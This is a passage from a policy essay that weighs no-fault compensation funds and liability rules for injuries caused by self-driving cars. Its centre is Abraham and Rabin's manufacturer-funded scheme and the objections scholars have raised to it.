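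MER excludes Level 3 cars, which sometimes require a human to take over. Abraham and Rabin leave them out because deciding whether the software or the human caused each crash would take more effort than it was worth. Charging for every vehicle, as Logue proposes, would also make that decision unnecessary. It would remove the need for special rules when an automated car hits a conventional driver, as long as both cars were new enough to fall under the law.

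But older cars would remain a problem. The Cato Institute article leaves open whether the plan would cover them, and Logue recognizes that new cars could become much more expensive than used ones, which would make them harder for poorer families to buy. If people therefore kept old cars longer, the plan would lose some of its safety benefit. Logue calls the plan a rough outline and says that researchers would have to test whether the deterrence works in practice.

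The cyclist would do fairly well. She could claim her full $1.9 million in economic losses and the cost of her bicycle, though probably nothing for pain and suffering. MER's maximum is about $1.8 million, including pain and suffering.

Logue has since moved much closer to Abraham and Rabin. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026) sketches a federal statute, modeled on workers' compensation, for physical injuries caused by AI systems, including automated vehicles. The statute would provide scheduled benefits that include non-financial losses, decide claims through an administrative process, and bar state lawsuits over the same injuries. Because it would apply to AI systems, it would seem to bring back the problem of deciding which cars count.

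Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the case for strict liability overlooks its effect on insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, and car buyers would be paying for a second layer through the price of the car. Geistfeld thinks the people strict liability is supposed to protect could end up worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth. Logue would answer that health premiums do not reward safer cars, so moving the cost to carmakers would prevent some harm. Neither argument shows how much harm it would prevent, which also matters for MER, because MER would pay medical bills before the victim's health insurer.

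Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer*, takes the opposite view from Logue. He argues that a supplier that shows its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, because the law should encourage people to adopt safer machines. A court would judge what the car did, much as it judges a human driver, instead of examining its design.

### Making the insurer pay first

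Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 changed whom the victim claims against. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. Victims do not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. They can recover ordinary court damages, although a court can reduce these if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer may then recover its money from anyone else legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

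The British scheme would suit the cyclist better than MER in some respects. She could claim her full lost wages and damages for pain and suffering. If the car hit her because its owner had failed to install a safety-critical software update, the insurer would have to pay her and could then pursue the owner. Under MER, she might have to sue the owner herself.

The Act still leaves insurers and manufacturers to argue over defects. To recover from a manufacturer, the insurer must show that the manufacturer would have been liable to the victim. An insurer is much better equipped to do this than an injured person, because it can afford engineers and may have dozens of similar claims to pursue together. But it may not pursue a claim as small as a broken wrist, and if it cannot prove a defect, its policyholders bear the cost through their premiums. The manufacturer then has less reason to prevent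 the next crash than it would if MER billed it directly.

The insurer's duty has been in force since April 2021, but at first it applied only to vehicles on a government list. That list was still empty when the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The new Act keeps the duty and replaces the list with a system for authorizing self-driving vehicles. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. There is therefore very little experience of how quickly insurers pay or how often they recover the money from manufacturers.

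An American state could not simply copy the rule, because British motor policies must cover injuries to other people without a financial limit, while many American states require only tens of thousands of dollars of coverage per person. If the car that hit the cyclist carried a $50,000 policy, its insurer could pay the full amount at once and she would still be $1.85 million short on medical bills and lost wages alone.

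## What are the criticisms of a no-fault fund, and how strong are they?

MER would pay the cyclist far more than a $50,000 policy could, and she would not have to win a lawsuit first. Few critics deny this, but several think Abraham and Rabin underestimate how hard such a fund would be to design and run.

### Is it too soon for one national system?

In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), Ryan Calo called the scheme sensible for the way Americans use cars today, but doubted that they would keep using them that way. He recalled that the Department of Transportation had misjudged this technology before. In the 1990s it expected the intelligence to be built into the road, with cars following virtual rails, and funded a much-praised demonstration in California in 1997. Engineers later put the intelligence in the car instead.

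MER assumes that individuals will own and insure their cars, but Calo expected technology companies and cities to own fleets. He also objected to a federal law that would stop states from experimenting, since workers' compensation, the model for MER, is itself state law.

Abraham and Rabin replied that doing nothing is also a choice, because product liability will govern these crashes unless Congress replaces it. They thought it made no difference who owned the cars, because a fleet owner can decide whether to insure its property just as a private owner can. They had also set the 25% trigger to give the country time to see how transport developed.

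Calo has been right about ownership so far. Waymo sells rides, and Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) counted at least six companies operating automated vehicles in Austin. Most experts whom Stanley, Grisé and Anderson interviewed for the RAND study *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (2020) also expected fleets. Private buyers are getting a different kind of automation. Axios cites a forecast that more than half of new American cars will offer hands-free driving by 2028, but MER would treat a car as conventional if its driver must stay ready to take over.

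Abraham and Rabin were right that the trigger leaves plenty of time. Americans have more than 280 million registered vehicles, so the fund would start when about 70 million were automated. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles in total. Even if they had driven all those miles in one year, the company would have needed only about 25,000 cars, each driving the roughly 11,000 miles a year of an ordinary private car. Rival fleets would have to be thousands of times larger than that to bring the country near the threshold.

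Fleet ownership does affect the trigger, however, because the trigger counts vehicles, while crashes depend on miles driven. If each driverless taxi drove five times as far as a private car, automated vehicles would do a quarter of all driving when they were only 6.25% of vehicles. By the time they reached 25% of vehicles and the fund opened, they would be doing 62.5% of all driving. Congress could avoid this delay by counting miles instead.

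Fleets also complicate the rule that injuries caused by an owner's negligence go to court. Abraham and Rabin accept in a footnote that a passenger could probably sue a ride company for poor maintenance. If that company also writes the software, a lawyer with a badly injured client has a strong reason to describe a driving error as poor maintenance, such as a botched update.

Calo also asked why surgical robots and drones should stay under ordinary law if courts cannot judge the algorithms in cars. Abraham and Rabin conceded that their theory might extend to those machines, but answered that Americans nearly always reform compensation one problem at a time. Congress has created separate funds for vaccine injuries and for the victims of the September 11 attacks, and two states have funds for certain birth injuries.

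### Which crashes belong to the car?

Ellen Bublick, in her Jotwell review, asks when a crash should be attributed to the automated vehicle and when to something else. Software will not remove rain, snow or badly designed junctions. She adds that cars may come to depend on signals from other vehicles and the road, so a thief who steals valuable metal from a smart road could cause a crash.

MER mostly avoids having to divide responsibility among causes. If a car skids on ice into a cyclist, its manufacturer pays the whole claim and nobody calculates how much the ice contributed. Abraham and Rabin favor this because it gives the manufacturer a reason to build a car that copes with ice. It may seem unfair to charge a carmaker when a dangerous bend in a county road contributed to the crash. The victim could still sue the county, but government immunity might defeat the claim.

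Judging fault is harder to avoid when a crash involves a conventional car. If the fund covered people in those cars but excluded the most reckless drivers, an official would have to judge how badly each driver drove and how much the automated vehicle contributed to the crash.

Bublick also found the plan less novel than its title, which refers to a new legal regime for a new era. She called it "sound and adaptive, but far from disruptive", because it applies an old theory of enterprise liability to a new product. Her criticism does not mean the plan would fail, but supporters still need to explain why automated cars should have such a plan when other products do not.

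She suggests that cars could report their errors automatically and companies could pay a fine for each error, such as running a red light, even if no one was hurt.

### Would manufacturers build safer cars?

In MER's first phase, a manufacturer with 20% of the market would pay 20% of every claim, no matter which company built the car. If it spent $300,000 to prevent a $1 million injury, it would save only $200,000 in charges and lose $100,000 overall. Experience rating solves this by making the manufacturer pay the full $1 million for an injury involving its own car.

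Judging companies by their claims works better for large fleets than for small ones. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a company whose cars drove 10 million miles a year would expect six or seven, but could have two or twelve by chance. The fund would therefore need several years of claims to judge it fairly. Bublick's fines might help, because cars presumably make mistakes much more often than they injure people.

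MER's limits also mean that manufacturers would not pay for some of the harm, such as the cyclist's last $600,000 in wages. Heirs could receive at most $1 million for a death, whereas the Department of Transportation, which would probably house the fund, valued a prevented death at $13.2 million when weighing safety rules in 2023.

Abraham and Rabin would leave damage to other people's property out of the fund and would prefer to abolish the carmaker's liability for it too, so the manufacturer would pay nothing for it. They reason that most owners have property insurance and that few would pay to prove a defect over a dent. But minor collisions are common, and a manufacturer that pays for none of them has less reason to study them. A company that owns its fleet would at least pay to repair its own cars.

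However, MER would charge manufacturers for nearly every injury, not just those for which the victim wins in court. Suppose a jury would award the cyclist $3 million and MER would pay her $1.8 million. The manufacturer would pay more on average in court only if people like her won more than 60% of the time. Claims about software design seem unlikely to succeed that often, so once experience rating began, MER could well give manufacturers a stronger incentive to prevent serious injuries. This is less certain for deaths, because the fund's limit is lower.

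There is some evidence that no-fault laws can increase traffic deaths. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, a study of every American state from 1982 to 1994, linked these laws with higher rates of fatal crashes. But the laws shielded careless drivers from lawsuits, whereas MER would charge the company that controls the driving, so the finding is weak evidence against MER.

### Should careful manufacturers pay less?

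Antonio Davola (2018), in *A Model for Tort Liability in a World of Driverless Cars*, considers MER the best strict liability scheme yet proposed for automated vehicles. He likes the fund because victims would know where to claim. But he objects that MER has "sticks, but no carrots", because a manufacturer pays the same for a gross mistake as for a failure that no engineer could have foreseen.

Davola fears that this would delay automated cars or make them expensive, and that people would die because they kept driving themselves. He borrows an example from Ryan Abbott. If a person and an automated car each drive 10 billion miles, the person kills 100 people and the car, which is ten times safer, kills 10. Making the car ten times safer again would cut total deaths from 110 to 101. Replacing the person with a second automated car would cut them to 20.

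The example is a good argument for cheap automated cars, but MER may not make them much more expensive. In *Compensation at the Crossroads*, Tracy Pearl proposes a different fund and guesses that it would pay out $2 billion a year. That is about $270 for each of the 7.4 million automated cars that Americans would buy annually by 2040, according to one forecast. Her total looks low for MER. If a quarter of all vehicles were automated and caused deaths at 15% of today's rate, they would kill about 1,500 people a year, and the fund could owe $1.5 billion for those deaths alone. But even three times Pearl's total would come to about $810 a car.

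Davola would have an administrative judge review every claim for negligence. A manufacturer would be negligent if the car's data made the software error easy to find and fix, or if its technology had fallen behind the rest of the industry. A negligent manufacturer would pay the whole claim. If the manufacturer wasn't negligent, a fund would pay, with half its money from manufacturers and half from the public, perhaps through a tax on miles driven. Victims would receive full compensation either way, including for property damage.

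Davola illustrates the difference with four imaginary manufacturers. The last column assumes that each one pays half the cost of its own non-negligent crashes.

| Manufacturer | Harm from negligence | Other harm | Charge under MER | Charge under Davola's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $700 |
| B | $500 | $300 | $800 | $650 |
| C | $0 | $400 | $400 | $200 |
| D | $300 | $100 | $400 | $350 |

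C and D do equal harm and pay equally under MER. Davola's scheme rewards C for its care, and the public pays the missing $700. This gives C less reason to look for ways to prevent crashes that nobody yet knows how to avoid, and encouraging that search is one of the main things Abraham and Rabin want from MER.

The review would also bring engineers back into the process, because deciding whether software has fallen behind the industry is close to deciding whether a better design was feasible. Davola would ask that question after every crash. At least the dispute would be about who pays, and the victim's compensation would be secure.

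He suspects that MER has the same weakness, because when two manufacturers' cars collide, someone must decide which caused the crash before dividing the cost. He seems to misread the plan, under which each manufacturer would pay for the people in its own car and an injured bystander would choose which of the two to claim from.

### Would the fund stay quick and cheap?

Earlier American schemes made similar promises. Nora Freeman Engstrom, Rabin's colleague at Stanford, has studied several of them. In *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012), she describes how, within a decade, no-fault car insurance went from seeming inevitable to seeming finished.

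Cost is the most worrying part of no-fault insurance's record. Insurance Journal (2010) reported RAND's finding that injury costs were 12% higher under no-fault than under liability insurance in 1987, and 73% higher by 2004. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes this mainly to rising medical costs. It also found that no-fault states had become more like other states in their levels of litigation and excessive claims.

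Michigan's no-fault law went furthest, offering unlimited medical benefits while giving insurers little power to control what doctors and hospitals charged. By 2019 the state's claim costs and premiums were the highest in the country, according to Born, Klein and Powell (2024), and it rewrote the law.

A hospital bill does not depend on who was driving, so Abraham and Rabin's reply to Vladeck, that such schemes dealt with human drivers, does not answer this objection. MER's medical benefits would also be unlimited, and it would pay before the victim's health insurer does. Engstrom identifies that payment order as a main reason why no-fault cost more than expected. Abraham and Rabin cite her finding but still choose that order, because manufacturers would otherwise escape much of the cost of their crashes. Their main safeguard is a small co-payment, which would hardly restrain a hospital that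 charges $300,000. The fund would probably need power to set medical prices. The risk of high medical costs is the best-supported objection to MER, though Congress could address it and keep the rest of the scheme.

Savings on lawyers would not leave much room for higher medical costs. Abraham and Rabin's published article cites a RAND estimate that a true no-fault system would cut overhead from 33% to 26%. A 2018 draft gave the overhead as about seven cents of every dollar, which appears to have been the saving. With overhead at 26%, victims would receive 74 cents of each dollar instead of 67, and a rise of about 10% in payments would use up the difference. Payments could easily rise by more than that, because Abraham and Rabin want MER to pay many people who would lose in court.

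Engstrom's other main example is the federal vaccine injury program, which Congress created in 1986. A tax of 75 cents on each dose finances it, and special masters at a federal court decide the claims. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), she examined nearly three decades of the program's work and concluded that its new procedures had largely failed to speed up decisions or make them more consistent. She told Stanford News (2015) that leaving the courts "in no way guarantees that claim resolution will be fast, simple or straightforward".

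She found a similar pattern elsewhere. *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort* (2015) describes claims leaving no-fault schemes and returning to the courts, while the schemes grow slower, more adversarial and more dependent on lawyers. The law professor Dorit Reiss objected in *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015) that these findings were no reason to abolish the vaccine program.

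Abraham and Rabin answer that schemes become combative when officials have to make many discretionary decisions about who qualifies, and that MER would require few. This is convincing for the cyclist, because the car clearly hit her, whereas it can be very hard to tell whether a vaccine caused a child's illness. It is less convincing for a passenger who develops back pain a week after a minor crash. Engstrom also found that the vaccine program took a long time to work out each person's compensation. MER's fixed schedule would simplify payments for pain and suffering, but someone would still have to estimate how long an injury will keep a person from work.

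### What injured people would give up

*Failed Experiment*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, argues that no-fault car insurance laws raise premiums and take away the right to full compensation. In a later report on self-driving cars, the group defends state liability law as a way to hold manufacturers to account.

Trial lawyers agree, but they have money at stake. A lawyer who takes a third of each award would earn much less if people could claim from a fund without a lawyer. Their trade group, the American Association for Justice, has lobbied Congress to preserve the right to sue makers of automated vehicles. Losing that right would mainly hurt people with severe injuries and good evidence. Someone with a broken wrist would lose little, because few lawyers would take the case.

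A better argument for lawsuits is that they uncover information. A victim's lawyer can force a company to hand over internal documents, and a lawsuit over a death in Georgia helped expose the faulty General Motors ignition switches that NHTSA had missed. Abraham and Rabin also doubt NHTSA's competence, citing a 2015 government audit that found its staff poorly trained in statistics and without clear priorities. Yet MER would bar most of the lawsuits that make up for such failures.

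Abraham and Rabin would keep suits for punitive damages, which could still expose the worst misconduct. They also suggest showing buyers each model's safety record and past charges. Buyers could then see which models had hurt people, but they still wouldn't learn what the company knew.

In *Compensation at the Crossroads*, Pearl proposes that everyone hurt by a fully automated vehicle first apply to a fund run by NHTSA. They could accept the fund's offer and give up their claim against the manufacturer, or refuse it and sue. Victims would therefore know how much the fund offers before deciding whether to risk a trial.

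Manufacturers could also choose whether to join. Those that did would have to share safety data with NHTSA and fix problems the agency identified, such as a weakness hackers could exploit. The data would replace some of the information that lawsuits now produce, if NHTSA had the staff to use it.

Pearl's fund would do less to reward safety because the tax on each car, split between buyer and seller, would be the same for dangerous and safe models. The companies most eager to join might be those that expected the most lawsuits. Abraham and Rabin decided against letting manufacturers opt in to MER because they feared that a company might join to escape claims over a bad design instead of correcting it. Pearl also models her fund on the vaccine program, but her view that the program has a good record is hard to reconcile with Engstrom's findings.

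### How insurers and lawmakers have responded

Stanley and colleagues at RAND discussed statutory no-fault schemes and other models with 43 experts from 35 organizations. They reported in 2020 that most of the experts expected American car insurance to adapt and thought it was too early for radical changes. That advice holds for now because the number of automated vehicles is still far below Abraham and Rabin's own threshold, but it is no argument against preparing a fund for later.

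Congress has not created a no-fault fund. Brookings' *Navigating the future* describes a more basic gap: no federal statute expressly allows cars to operate without a human driver. Washington's transport department surveyed the states' rules in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026) and still called for federal and state law to be compatible.

Australian officials have come closer to the idea. In 2019 the National Transport Commission's *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* warned that people hurt by an automated vehicle might receive less than other crash victims under existing injury schemes, or nothing. It proposed a national approach to covering them.
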